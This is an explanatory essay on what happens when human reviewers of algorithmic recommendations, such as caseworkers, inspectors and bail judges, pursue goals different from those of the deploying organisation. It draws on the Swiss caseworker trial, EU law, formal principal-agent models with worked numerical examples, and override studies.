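# When human reviewers do not share the goals of the organisation that deploys an algorithm

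## The organisation, the algorithm and the reviewer

Courts, welfare offices, tax authorities and banks often use an algorithm to recommend what to do in a case, but leave the decision to a judge, caseworker, inspector or loan officer, who considers the recommendation along with the rest of the file. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop. Most discussion of it concerns accuracy: how well the algorithm predicts, how often the human catches its mistakes, and whether the two together do better than either would alone.

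An organisation chooses an algorithm for some purpose, but the person who reviews its output may have a different one. The organisation can then fail to achieve its purpose even when the algorithm is accurate and the reviewer is competent, and better predictions alone will not fix this.

### Choosing a course for a job seeker

In 2005 the Swiss State Secretariat for Economic Affairs tested a statistical system in 21 employment offices. Swiss caseworkers can send an unemployed person to a training course or a temporary work programme, and a job seeker who refuses has their benefit suspended. Earlier evaluations had found that such programmes did little good on average and sometimes did harm, so the Secretariat wanted to send people only to programmes that would benefit them.

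As Behncke, Frölich and Lechner (2009) describe in *Targeting Labour Market Programmes*, the system used a large administrative database to estimate how many of the next twelve months each job seeker would spend in stable employment after starting each of six to eight kinds of programme, or none for now. Stable employment meant a spell of work lasting at least three months. The system updated these estimates every second week and marked the programmes that were statistically the best. Caseworkers were advised to choose from that set, with a slight preference for the programme with the highest estimate, but they were free to choose something else.

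The Secretariat was the deploying organisation, which chooses an algorithm and the purpose it is meant to serve. The caseworker was the reviewer, who sees the algorithm's output on a case and makes the final decision. The estimate of months in work is a prediction, a statement about a fact. "Send her on the computer course" is a recommendation, which also requires somebody to decide what the months in work are worth and over what period to count them. The Secretariat counted one year. If it had counted five years, or divided the months by the cost of the course, the same data could easily have produced a different recommendation. A final decision that differs from the recommendation is an override, and the caseworker's freedom to make one is called discretion.

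In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) also use employment offices as their example. Their formal model has a "strategic" decision-maker who chooses the algorithm and a "practical" one who makes decisions about individuals. They add that the practical decision-maker is many people in many local offices, who know a lot about the labour market but very little about algorithms.

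The Swiss researchers gave 146 randomly chosen caseworkers access to the system, while the other 137 worked as before. They also computed recommendations for the second group's clients but did not show them to the caseworkers, so they knew how often caseworkers would choose the recommended programme without help. These caseworkers chose the top recommended programme 12% of the time and one of the wider set of best bets 29% of the time. The figures were the same in the group with access. By the definition above, nearly nine in ten decisions in that group were overrides of the top recommendation, but in most of them the caseworker had not seen the recommendation, since caseworkers looked at the predictions for only 37% of the job seekers concerned. This group was fairly willing, because the researchers had left out caseworkers who said beforehand that they would not take part.

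### Why organisations keep a reviewer

An organisation could avoid this result by letting the algorithm decide, and some come close to doing so. Behncke and colleagues describe an American scheme, running since 1994, in which states rank new claimants by their probability of using up their unemployment benefit. The states then refer claimants automatically to job-search services, starting with the highest-ranked, until the places run out. Such a rule treats people in different towns alike and saves caseworkers a lot of haggling with clients.

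Most organisations that make decisions about individuals still want a person at the end of the process. One reason is that algorithms make mistakes, which a person may notice. Another is that the reviewer may have private information, meaning relevant facts that the algorithm lacks. A caseworker who has met someone in person has some idea of their motivation and how they come across to an employer, both of which would be hard to record in a database without a lot of measurement error.

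Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, add two reasons for human oversight that have less to do with getting the answer right. A machine has no legal personality and cannot be liable, so keeping a human in charge means somebody can answer for the decision. A human can also respond to circumstances that a uniform standard does not account for. Their example is a teacher who extends deadlines after learning that a failing student is looking after younger siblings at home. They are less confident that overseers will catch errors, since overseers may rely too heavily on the system or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it.

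Another, more practical reason is that staff resist being replaced. Canada spent the second half of the 1990s developing a system much like the Swiss one. Behncke and colleagues report that it never went into use, partly because of concerns about data security and partly because front-line staff saw it as a threat to their jobs, even though the plan left them full discretion.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that adding a human does not ensure better outcomes. It calls oversight "meaningful" when the human improves the quality of the decisions. This test is sensible, but it assumes that everyone agrees on what a better decision is. The same assumption underlies the idea that reviewers help by catching errors and using private information. A caseworker who knows that a client is shy can use that knowledge to find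 him a job sooner, as the EDPS had in mind, or to spare him a course he would hate, which it did not.

### What European law requires

European Union law gives organisations a further reason to keep a reviewer. Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

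Article 22 has applied since May 2018. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on a reform of the GDPR (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament still had to agree its own position before talks could start (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*), so the 2016 wording stands.

An Austrian dispute shows that an algorithm's legality can depend on its reviewers' authority. Austria's public employment service developed an algorithm that estimates job seekers' chances on the labour market, and planned to make advisers use it from January 2021 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). The data protection authority banned it in August 2020. A lower court sided with the employment service, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, the high administrative court, set that ruling aside in December 2023, and the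 lower court had to reconsider the case. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the lower court found the system lawful in September 2025 because advisers keep full authority over the decision and can override the algorithm using additional information. If advisers pursue their own aims, the employment service therefore cannot take the decision away from them without reopening the legal question.

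The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stop it, and disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Article 26, *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The stated aim of this oversight is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which may differ from an organisation's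 purpose in buying the system.

These duties do not bind anyone yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed them as follows:

| High-risk system | Oversight rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in listed sensitive areas | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems meant for public authorities and already in service when the rules start | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

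The European Commission names education, employment, migration and border control among the sensitive areas. The rules cover other systems already in service on the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

### When the reviewer wants something else

Goal divergence is a difference between the outcomes the organisation wants from the system and those the reviewer tries to bring about. It has three main forms. A reviewer may hold different values, like a judge who thinks a young defendant deserves a second chance even when the risk is higher than the court's policy accepts. A reviewer may have interests of her own, such as a promotion, a bonus, or avoiding bad press. Or she may be unwilling to make the effort to check, and approve whatever the algorithm recommends, which critics call rubber-stamping.

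Most of the Swiss caseworkers had different priorities from the law they worked under. Swiss unemployment insurance law, as Behncke and colleagues read it, puts rapid reintegration into work well ahead of long-run reintegration and gives no weight to the client's personal wellbeing. When a questionnaire asked caseworkers for their primary goal with low-skilled clients, about 40% chose improving the client's personal situation, 35% chose long-run reintegration, and 25% chose rapid reintegration.

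A difference in goals is a separate problem from inaccuracy. Suppose the algorithm predicts that a warehouse worker will spend four of the next twelve months in stable work with no programme, six after job-search training, and three after a long vocational course, because the course itself takes up most of the year. It therefore recommends job-search training. A caseworker who cares where he will be in five years sends him on the vocational course, even if she accepts all three predictions. Halving the algorithm's error would not change her decision.

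Overrides are an unreliable sign that a reviewer's goals differ from the organisation's. A caseworker who shares the organisation's aim may override the algorithm because she knows something it does not, or because she has made a mistake. She may also dislike taking advice from a computer, even one with a better record than hers, which researchers call algorithm aversion. An organisation also cannot conclude from a lack of overrides that its reviewers share its goals, because they may be approving recommendations without checking them.

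### Principals, agents and street-level bureaucrats

Economists would recognise this as a principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and whom you cannot fully observe, to pursue your aims. Tschiatschek and colleagues treat the reviewer as the agent and whoever chose the algorithm as the principal. The problem requires both different aims and limited observation. If the caseworker wanted what the Secretariat wanted, the lack of observation would matter much less. In practice, the caseworker meets the client, while the Secretariat receives a database entry. If the Secretariat could see everything the caseworker sees, it could identify the overrides that served its purpose and reverse the rest.

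Behncke and colleagues thought a statistical system might help with this. They argue that caseworkers follow their own convictions and probably care less than taxpayers do about what programmes cost, whereas the system has a single defined target. But the trial left them with a dilemma. Caseworkers may ignore the system if they have no incentive to use it, but an organisation that severely restricts their discretion loses their private information and much of their motivation.

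The trial does not prove that caseworkers ignored the system because they had different goals. The researchers suggest that over-confidence may have played a part, with caseworkers trusting their own experience over any statistics. *Targeting Labor Market Programs to Jobseekers Who Need Them Most in Switzerland*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, adds that caseworkers may have feared the tool would later restrict their autonomy. Earlier Swiss research had found that the programmes caseworkers chose did no more for clients' employment than randomly chosen ones would have done. This could be because caseworkers could not tell which programme worked best, or because they could tell but had a different goal.

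Political scientists have also studied the same officials. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) describes teachers, police officers, social workers and others who deal with the public face to face and have real discretion over what each person gets. These "street-level bureaucrats" have too many cases, too little time, and vague or conflicting instructions. They cope by developing routines and shortcuts, and by choosing whom to spend their effort on. Lipsky argued that these choices, added together, become the policy in practice, whatever the legislature wrote.

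Swiss employment offices fit the description well. Some caseworkers in the trial had as many as 150 clients at a time. Federal law sets out in some detail when to penalise an unemployed person who is not looking hard enough for work, but Behncke and colleagues report that the use of these penalties differs substantially between caseworkers and between offices.

Economists who use the principal-agent account usually take the principal's goal as given and count any departure from it as a loss. Lipsky leaves more room for the possibility that the goal is contradictory or unfunded, and that front-line officials have to turn it into something workable.

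## How a reviewer with other goals changes what a system achieves

Tschiatschek and colleagues take the organisation's goal as given, express it as a formula, and study how much of it is still achieved when someone else makes the final decisions.

In their model, a person has a true state that nobody sees in full. The algorithm uses some recorded features, like age and work history, to make a prediction, such as the probability that she will find a job within three months. It turns the prediction into a recommended treatment. The reviewer sees the prediction, the recommendation and things about the person that are not in the record, then chooses her treatment. Her state and treatment together determine her outcome. A caseworker may use the unrecorded facts deliberately because they are informative, which can help, or without noticing because he is prejudiced, which can harm.

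The organisation picks the algorithm $A$ that maximises

$$F(A) = g(A) + \sum_{m=1}^{l} w_m\,\rho_m(A)$$

Here $g$ is the main objective, such as accuracy or the number of people in work. Each $\rho_m$ is a statistic about society, such as the change in women's unemployment, and the weight $w_m$ reflects how much the organisation cares about it. A statistic that the organisation wants to keep low gets a negative weight. The same formula can score reviewers' decisions, because they also produce a level of accuracy and social statistics. A reviewer whose goals differ from the organisation's would use different weights or a different $g$.

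Few organisations have written such a formula down. Tschiatschek and colleagues accept this, and suggest interviewing the managers about their values, drafting a formula, and revising it until the managers agree it reflects what they want.

### Reviewers with a free hand

The authors' Observation 1 is that an organisation has no control over what it achieves if its reviewers can override anything. Such reviewers can carry out any policy they like, whichever algorithm the organisation bought.

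"No control" here means that the organisation has no guarantee of getting the result it wants. Reviewers who share its goal, or who follow recommendations out of habit, may still deliver that result. But in the Swiss trial, which came close to the extreme case, access to the system did little to change caseworkers' choices, so a better algorithm would probably have made little difference.

### Reviewers with a limited number of overrides

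An organisation could respond by capping the share of cases in which reviewers may change the algorithm's recommendation. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that, even with a cap of $\varepsilon$, an organisation that ignores its reviewers when choosing an algorithm can pick the wrong one by its own standard (Observation 2).

They prove it with an example. The organisation cares only about accuracy, say in predicting who will not find a job without training, and it has two algorithms to choose from. $A_1$ is more accurate than $A_2$, but by less than $\varepsilon$. Reviewers can spot the mistakes of $A_2$ but not those of $A_1$. If the organisation chooses $A_1$, review does not improve accuracy. If it chooses $A_2$, the reviewers use their whole allowance to correct mistakes, and accuracy rises by $\varepsilon$, to above that of $A_1$. Suppose the cap is 10%, $A_1$ is 80% accurate and $A_2$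 is 75% accurate. After review, $A_1$ is still 80% accurate and $A_2$ is 85% accurate. This could happen if the mistakes of $A_1$ come from events that nobody could foresee, while $A_2$ lacks a fact that is obvious at an interview, such as how well the client speaks the local language.

The reviewer in this proof shares the organisation's goal of accuracy and is good at achieving it. So the proof gives organisations a reason to consider reviewers when they choose an algorithm, but it does not show that different goals cause harm.

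It also shows only that such a situation can exist. How common it is depends on how close the algorithms are in performance. If every case counts the same, as it does for accuracy, changing a share $\varepsilon$ of the decisions can move the result by at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction. An algorithm that leads by more than $2\varepsilon$ before review will therefore still lead afterwards. For example, if reviewers can change at most 1% of decisions, an algorithm with a lead of three percentage points will keep the lead.

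### Twenty places on a course

That protection disappears when some decisions matter much more than others, and a reviewer with different goals may well choose to change the ones that matter most.

Suppose an employment office has 100 job seekers and 20 places on a course, and wants to get as many extra people into work as possible. The course raises the chance of finding a job by 30 percentage points for the ten job seekers who have the best prospects without it, by 10 points for ten others, and by 5 points for the remaining 80, who include the neediest.

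Algorithm 1 recommends the course for the 20 people who gain most, which yields 10 × 0.3 + 10 × 0.1 = 4 extra jobs. The caseworkers think that at least five places should go to the neediest, and they take those places from the people with the best prospects, who will probably find work anyway. Five people lose a place and five gain one, which changes 10% of the decisions and reduces the number of extra jobs from 4 to 2.75.

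Algorithm 2 reserves five places for the neediest from the start, taking those places from the group that gains 10 points. This gives the caseworkers what they wanted, so they do not change its recommendations.

| Group | People | Gain from the course | Places, Algorithm 1 | Places, Algorithm 1 after review | Places, Algorithm 2 (before and after review) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best prospects | 10 | 30 points | 10 | 5 | 10 |
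| Moderate gain | 10 | 10 points | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 5 points | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| **Extra jobs** | | | **4** | **2.75** | **3.75** |

Algorithm 1 is ahead by a quarter of a job when the office compares the algorithms without review, but behind by a whole job after review. The caseworkers changed a tenth of the decisions and removed almost a third of the benefit, so capping the number of overrides is a poor way to limit the damage they can do.

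Algorithm 2 is only a good choice if the office is right about its caseworkers. If they would have left Algorithm 1 alone, the office loses a quarter of an extra job by switching. If a fraction $p$ of offices have caseworkers who would step in, Algorithm 1 yields $4 - 1.25p$ extra jobs on average, which is less than Algorithm 2's 3.75 once $p$ exceeds one in five. It also matters why the caseworkers step in and whose places they take. If they object to giving any places to people who would find work anyway, they will override Algorithm 2 as well. If they had taken the five places from the group that gains 10 points, Algorithm 1 would also have yielded 3.75 extra jobs, and the office would have had no reason to switch.

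### Planning for the worst

An organisation seldom knows in advance what its reviewers will do. For this case Tschiatschek and colleagues suggest choosing the algorithm with the best worst case:

$$A^* = \arg\max_{A}\ \min_{\pi \in \Pi(A)} F(\pi)$$

$\Pi(A)$ is the set of policies that reviewers could bring about when the organisation uses algorithm $A$. For each algorithm, the organisation finds the lowest score among these policies. It then picks the algorithm for which this lowest score is highest.

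The answer depends heavily on what goes into $\Pi(A)$. If reviewers can do anything, the set is the same for every algorithm, so all the algorithms tie. Suppose instead that the employment office allows any changes to 10% of decisions, as long as the caseworkers fill all 20 places. The worst they can do to Algorithm 1 is to move five places from the people with the best prospects to people who gain 5 points, which leaves 2.75 extra jobs. The same move under Algorithm 2 leaves 2.5. The rule therefore recommends Algorithm 1, which is the wrong choice for the office's actual caseworkers. To get the right answer, the office would have to restrict $\Pi(A)$ to changes that these caseworkers would want to make, so it would still need to know their goals.

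*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) considers a narrower and more practical set of reviewer behaviours. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet assume that the reviewer follows the recommendation with probability $\theta$ and otherwise does what she did before the algorithm arrived, which an organisation can estimate from its own records. They also prove that the best advice is the same whether her departures are random or chosen to do as much harm as possible, provided that she follows the advice at least a share $\theta$ of the time and otherwise returns to her old practice.

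One of their results limits the scope of Observation 2. If cases are independent and each decision has no effect on later ones, partial compliance makes the outcome worse, but the best recommendation is the same whatever $\theta$ is. In the course example, a caseworker who ignored the screen at random in one case out of five would cut Algorithm 1's lead from 0.25 jobs to 0.2, but could never reverse it. The ranking reverses only because the caseworkers' overrides depend on what the algorithm recommends. They object to Algorithm 1's recommendations and accept Algorithm 2's.

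When decisions follow one another, even a reviewer who departs from the algorithm's advice at random can do great harm. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a small artificial problem, which they suggest reading as a doctor and an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor's usual practice is safe. The algorithm recommends the new treatment, which is slightly better provided that she also follows its advice at the next step. If she starts it and then returns to her usual practice, the patient ends up in a permanently bad state. In their illustrative numbers, the usual practice scores 0.5 and full compliance scores 0.55. A doctor who follows the advice half the time scores 0.275, much worse than without the algorithm. The advice beats her old practice only if she follows it more than 95% of the time. They prove that, for any level of compliance short of complete, there are problems in which the loss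 compared with the old practice is arbitrarily large.

Their simulations of more ordinary problems show smaller losses. In one, a standard exercise about when to repair a machine, the operator's habit is never to repair. Advice that ignores partial compliance then achieves up to 13.34% less return than the best advice, but does just as well once the operator complies at least 88% of the time. With a more sensible habit, the largest loss is about 4%.

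### Simulated reviewers and Boston house prices

Tschiatschek and colleagues also ran experiments to measure how far a reviewer can move an organisation's values. They wanted data on job seekers but found that most public employment datasets contain no information about individuals, so they used the Boston housing data, a standard test set with 506 cases and 13 features. Each case is a census tract, according to CMU Statistics' *Boston Housing and fairness assessment*, so the experiments treat neighbourhoods as individuals.

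The task was to predict whether the median home value in a tract was above or below the median for the whole dataset. The researchers chose two sensitive attributes that should not influence the prediction: a column they call "proportion of blacks" and the property tax rate. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model that outputs a probability, and penalised it for each attribute $l$ by

$$\rho_l = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(x_l^{(i)} - \bar{x}_l\right) d\left(x^{(i)}\right)\right|$$

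where $x_l^{(i)}$ is the value of the attribute in tract $i$, $\bar{x}_l$ is its mean, and $d$ is the model's prediction. The penalty is zero when the tracts that the model labels as expensive have, on average, the same value of the attribute as all tracts. The organisation's weights on the two penalties were 0.5 and 0.25.

In their first experiment, the reviewer was a second classifier with different weights. They searched for all the pairs of weights that gave the same decisions as the organisation's in at least 99% of cases, so decisions on about five of the 506 tracts could differ. A wide range of weights met this test. The researchers conclude that a reviewer who can override just 1% of recommendations can replace the organisation's values with quite different ones, and that the organisation has handed over some of its power.

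A less alarming reading of this result is that if very different weights lead to nearly identical decisions, a reviewer who holds those weights changes very little for the people affected. An organisation cares about its weights because of the outcomes they lead to, and comparing weights and decisions does not show how far the social statistics move.

Their next experiment did measure the statistics, and this time the reviewer corrected the algorithm's recommendations to match the recorded truth. The researchers picked the corrections at random, increased their number step by step, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. The statistics worsened as the reviewer corrected more decisions, though they varied widely between runs with the same number of corrections. The researchers attribute the decline to bias in the data. Expensive tracts differed from cheap ones in racial makeup and tax rate,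 so each accurate correction tended to bring back a disparity that the penalty had removed. A reviewer who aims only for accuracy can therefore undo progress towards a goal she doesn't know about. The size of this effect is unclear because the researchers rescaled the changes to run from 0 to 1.

The Boston Housing data are a weak basis for any number. *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset*, written for users of Fairlearn, a software library that measures unfairness in algorithms, explains that the race column contains 1000(*Bk* − 0.63)², where *Bk* is the share of Black residents in the town, rather than the share itself. The economists who built the dataset in the 1970s chose this formula because they assumed that house prices fall as the share rises to 63% and then rise again, and they gave no basis for the threshold. A town that is 26% Black and a town that is entirely Black get the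 same value, so a model that balances this column does not balance race. The machine-learning library scikit-learn has dropped the dataset, and Fairlearn strongly discourages its use for prediction.

Tschiatschek and colleagues present their classifier as an example and expect other models to lead to similar insights. They may be right, since neither of their two observations depends on the choice of model. They presented the work as a poster at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2024. The experiments involved no human reviewers, so they do not show how often real reviewers depart from an organisation's values, or in which direction.

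### Missing a goal that everyone shares

Some of an organisation's goals concern the population as a whole, but each caseworker sees only the clients of one office. This is a further problem for an organisation with many reviewers, and it would remain even if every reviewer agreed with those goals.

Suppose two offices both want men and women to have the same chance of getting a place on a course. The city office has 80 male clients and 20 female ones, and enough places for half of them. The rural office has 20 male clients and 80 female ones, and enough places for a tenth of them. Each office treats its men and women alike.

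| Office | Men | Women | Men on the course | Women on the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 80 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Rural | 20 | 80 | 2 | 8 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 42 | 18 |

Men are more than twice as likely as women to get a place, although no caseworker has favoured anybody. The caseworkers cannot easily correct this. With 50 places in the city and 10 in the country, enrolling equal numbers of men and women overall would require the city office to enrol all its women and the rural office to enrol no men. The sensible solution is to move places between the offices, but no caseworker has the authority to do that.

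Tschiatschek and colleagues suppose that reviewer $k$ deals with a population that has the distribution $p_k(x, y)$, where $x$ stands for people's features and $y$ for their outcomes, and that the whole population is a mixture of these distributions. If each reviewer finds the best decisions for her own $p_k$, the combined decisions may not be the best for the mixture. The problem arises for goals that compare groups across offices, as most measures of fairness do. A goal that adds up cases, such as the total number of jobs, avoids this problem unless the offices draw on a common pool of places.

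Researchers in federated learning, which trains one model on data that stay with separate "clients" such as hospitals, banks or phones, have proved similar results about fairness. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2023) contains a proof that a model can be fair within each client and still be unfair to the population as a whole. The reverse also holds, because unfairness in one place can cancel out unfairness in another. Suppose one office enrols 20 men and 10 women, and another enrols 10 men and 20 women, for a total of 30 each. If a caseworker in the first office corrects its imbalance by enrolling 15 of each, the totals become 25 men and 35 women.

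The difficulty shrinks as the local populations become more alike. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (2023) includes a proof that, for a certain class of fairness measures, overall unfairness cannot exceed a limit that depends on local unfairness and on how much the local populations differ. If each of the two offices in the example had 50 men and 50 women, the city would enrol 25 of each and the rural office 5 of each, so the totals for men and women would match. In practice, employment offices serve different populations because towns differ. An organisation may want both local and overall fairness, and *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) sets out a way to specify this, with one tolerance for the whole population and a separate one for each client (here, each office).

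Tschiatschek and colleagues tested this on the Boston data. They split the tracts into two groups at a value of 50 in the race column, trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. They compared three strategies. The first applied the organisation's best policy to everybody. In the second, local reviewers corrected a share of the decisions to match the recorded truth. In the third, local reviewers understood the organisation's goal and pursued it within their own half of the data.

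| Strategy | Race column penalty | Tax rate penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation's policy for everybody | 6.65 ± 0.58 | 3.40 ± 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Local corrections to match the record | 7.99 ± 0.56 | 3.56 ± 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Organisation's goal, pursued locally | 5.94 ± 0.53 | 3.88 ± 0.29 | 0.48 |

Lower penalties are better, and the figures after ± are standard errors. Reviewers who pursued the goal locally did better than the "global optimum" on the race column and on accuracy, and worse only on the tax rate. With the weights from the earlier experiments, their combined penalty is 3.94, against 4.18 for the organisation's policy, so uncoordinated reviewers came out slightly ahead on unseen data. These figures give little support to the researchers' view that the organisation's policy is the best available trade-off and that the table shows local strategies upsetting it.

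The differences are also small compared with the noise. The largest gap from the organisation's policy, 1.34 on the race column, is about 1.7 standard errors if the estimates are independent. The test set has only about 100 tracts, so each tract changes accuracy by about one percentage point. The researchers divided the tracts at the median, so guessing would be right about half the time, and an accuracy of 0.45 is worse than that. The split is also odd because of the formula behind the race column. A cut at 50 separates towns that are roughly 41% to 85% Black from all the others, which groups nearly all-white towns with nearly all-Black ones. The table therefore adds little to the case for coordination, which rests on sound mathematics.

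### Evidence from people, and later models

An organisation that worries about discrimination might choose an algorithm that ignores gender or race. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (2021) presents a formal model in which, when the reviewer is biased, leaving out this information may fail to reduce disparities in the final decisions and can even increase them. One plausible reason is that a reviewer who gets no information about how gender matters relies on their own assumptions. In the paper's lab experiment, predictions that used gender-specific information reduced the average gender gap in people's decisions. This fits Observation 2, since an algorithm that looks fairer on its own may be less fair after review. The experiment covers a single prediction task, and the theory depends on specific assumptions about the data and the reviewer.

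Human review can also move a system's results in the direction the organisation wants. In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2025) estimate that disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status in investigations were smaller when staff made decisions with the algorithm's help than they would have been if the algorithm had decided alone.

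Recent theory has been slow to address conflicting goals. In the basic model of *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025), a person hands a case to the machine exactly when the machine would do better. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), which studies algorithms that draw a decision-maker's attention to particular facts, treats the designer and the decision-maker as fully aligned and lists different preferences as a natural extension.

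*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) does study this conflict. In its model, an algorithm narrows many options to a short list, and a person who is not quite sure of her own preferences picks from it. Surprisingly, she can do better with an algorithm built on different preferences than with one built on hers, because the misaligned algorithm makes different mistakes. But the benefit is to the person choosing. In an employment office that would be the caseworker, whose satisfaction is not what the organisation set out to maximise.

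The model closest to the course example comes from *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (November 2026), which deals with drivers, thermostats and irrigation. It describes the human response as a probability distribution over actions that depends on both the recommendation and the situation. A person in this model can therefore accept one kind of advice and reject another, as the caseworkers do with Algorithms 1 and 2. A cap on overrides or a fixed rate of compliance cannot capture that. An employment office could try to estimate such a distribution from its own records, but it would first have to show its caseworkers both kinds of recommendation.

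## How to tell a different goal from a mistake or from better information

An employment office records the algorithm's recommendation, the caseworker's decision and, some months later, whether the client found work, but not the caseworker's reasons for the decision. The office needs to know those reasons before it decides whether to improve the algorithm or limit the caseworkers' discretion.

### Five reasons for an override

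Suppose a city's algorithm puts a new restaurant at the top of an inspector's list because its kitchen is likely to break hygiene rules, but she inspects an old burger bar instead. She may accept the prediction but have a different goal, such as giving new businesses time to settle in. She may have made a wrong prediction, such as that older kitchens are dirtier. She may have private information, such as a tip that the burger bar's refrigerator has broken. Algorithm aversion may lead her to refuse advice from a computer that she would take from a colleague. Or she may be serving a second aim that the department holds but the algorithm leaves out, such as less driving.

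If the department records outcomes as well as decisions, each reason tends to leave its own pattern:

| Reason | Pattern in the data |
|---|---|
| Different goal | The organisation's main target suffers, something the reviewer cares about improves, and the overrides keep favouring the same kind of case |
| Wrong prediction | The target suffers and nothing else improves; the overrides often follow a feature that predicts little |
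| Private information | The target improves in the cases she overrides, and the recorded facts do not explain which cases she picks |
| Algorithm aversion | She decides much as she did before the algorithm arrived, but accepts the same advice when it seems to come from a person |
| Second aim of the organisation | The target suffers and another measure that the organisation cares about improves |

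A reviewer's own goal looks almost the same as a second aim of the organisation. Data can show that the inspector found fewer violations and drove fewer miles, but only the department can say whether it wanted her to give up some violations to save driving.

The override rate does not show whether reviewers are pursuing a different goal, making a mistake or using better information. Two inspectors who each skip one recommendation in ten have the same rate, even if one acts on good tips and the other on superstition. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges and found that those who did better than the algorithm overrode it about as often as those who did worse.

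### Bail judges at the same release rate

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until the case is over. The data cover 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States from October 2016 to March 2020. Under the law there, judges are supposed to release most defendants and consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends.

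The algorithm was a simple points system based on facts such as the defendant's age, past convictions and pending charges. It produced two scores from 1 to 6, one for each kind of misconduct. It recommended detention for every defendant with the top score for new arrests, about 16% of cases, and release for the rest. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

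Some of these overrides may occur only because a judge accepts more or less risk than the people who set the cut-off. That difference in goals is not evidence of how well she predicts. Angelova and colleagues control for this difference by comparing each judge with the algorithm when it releases the same share of defendants as she does.

Take 100 defendants, and suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 80 of them. A judge releases only 60, so she has overridden at least 20 recommendations. The comparison ignores the figure of 80 and asks what would have happened if the algorithm had also released 60. It would have chosen the 60 with the lowest scores, and 6 of them would have offended. (For simplicity, "offending" here includes missing a court date.)

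If 6 of the judge's 60 offend, she is merely stricter than the recommendation. If 4 offend, she judges risk better than the algorithm, probably because she has information it lacks. If 9 offend, she judges risk less accurately than the algorithm, or she has a different goal.

In symbols, the effect of judge $j$'s discretion is

$$\Delta M_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

where $M_j$ is the share of the defendants she releases who commit misconduct. $M_{s(j)}$ is the same share for the algorithm, when the cut-off $s(j)$ makes it release as many people as she does. For the judge with 9 offenders, the difference is 9/60 − 6/60, or 5 percentage points.

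### Filling in the missing outcomes

Nobody can observe $M_{s(j)}$ directly, because the algorithm's 60 would include some people whom the judge kept in jail, and a person in jail has no chance to miss a court date. Guessing does not help much, because the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm comes out anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the researchers assume that none or all of the detained defendants would have offended.

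They get round this by using the court's rota. The court sits around the clock, with about 60 judges taking turns, so the judge a defendant gets depends on when the police bring him in and not on the details of his case. After an adjustment for the shift and the date, every judge sees roughly the same mix of people. A defendant whom one judge detains therefore has close counterparts whom another judge released. The method runs as follows:

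1. Pick a cut-off, say the 80% of defendants with the lowest risk scores.
2. For each judge, work out what share of this group she released, and what share of those she released committed misconduct.
3. Fit a straight line through the judges' results and extend it to a judge who releases the whole group. If judges who release 80% of the group see 12% misconduct, those who release 90% see 13%, and those who release 95% see 13.5%, the line reaches 14% at full release. This is the estimate for an algorithm that releases everyone below the cut-off.
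4. Repeat this for other cut-offs, and compare each judge with the estimate at her own release rate.

The line needs little extrapolation, because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. In the real data, the line gave a misconduct rate of 13.8% for defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release and 14.7% for all defendants.

A judge with few cases can also look good or bad by chance. The researchers correct for this statistically when they estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but they warn that the figures for individual judges are mostly too noisy to rely on. This matters for any court that wants to leave discretion only to its most skilled judges.

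### What the comparison found

At the judges' existing release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. When the researchers built a stronger machine-learning model from the same facts, 95% of judges did worse than that model. The 90% and 10% estimates are the same in the version that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

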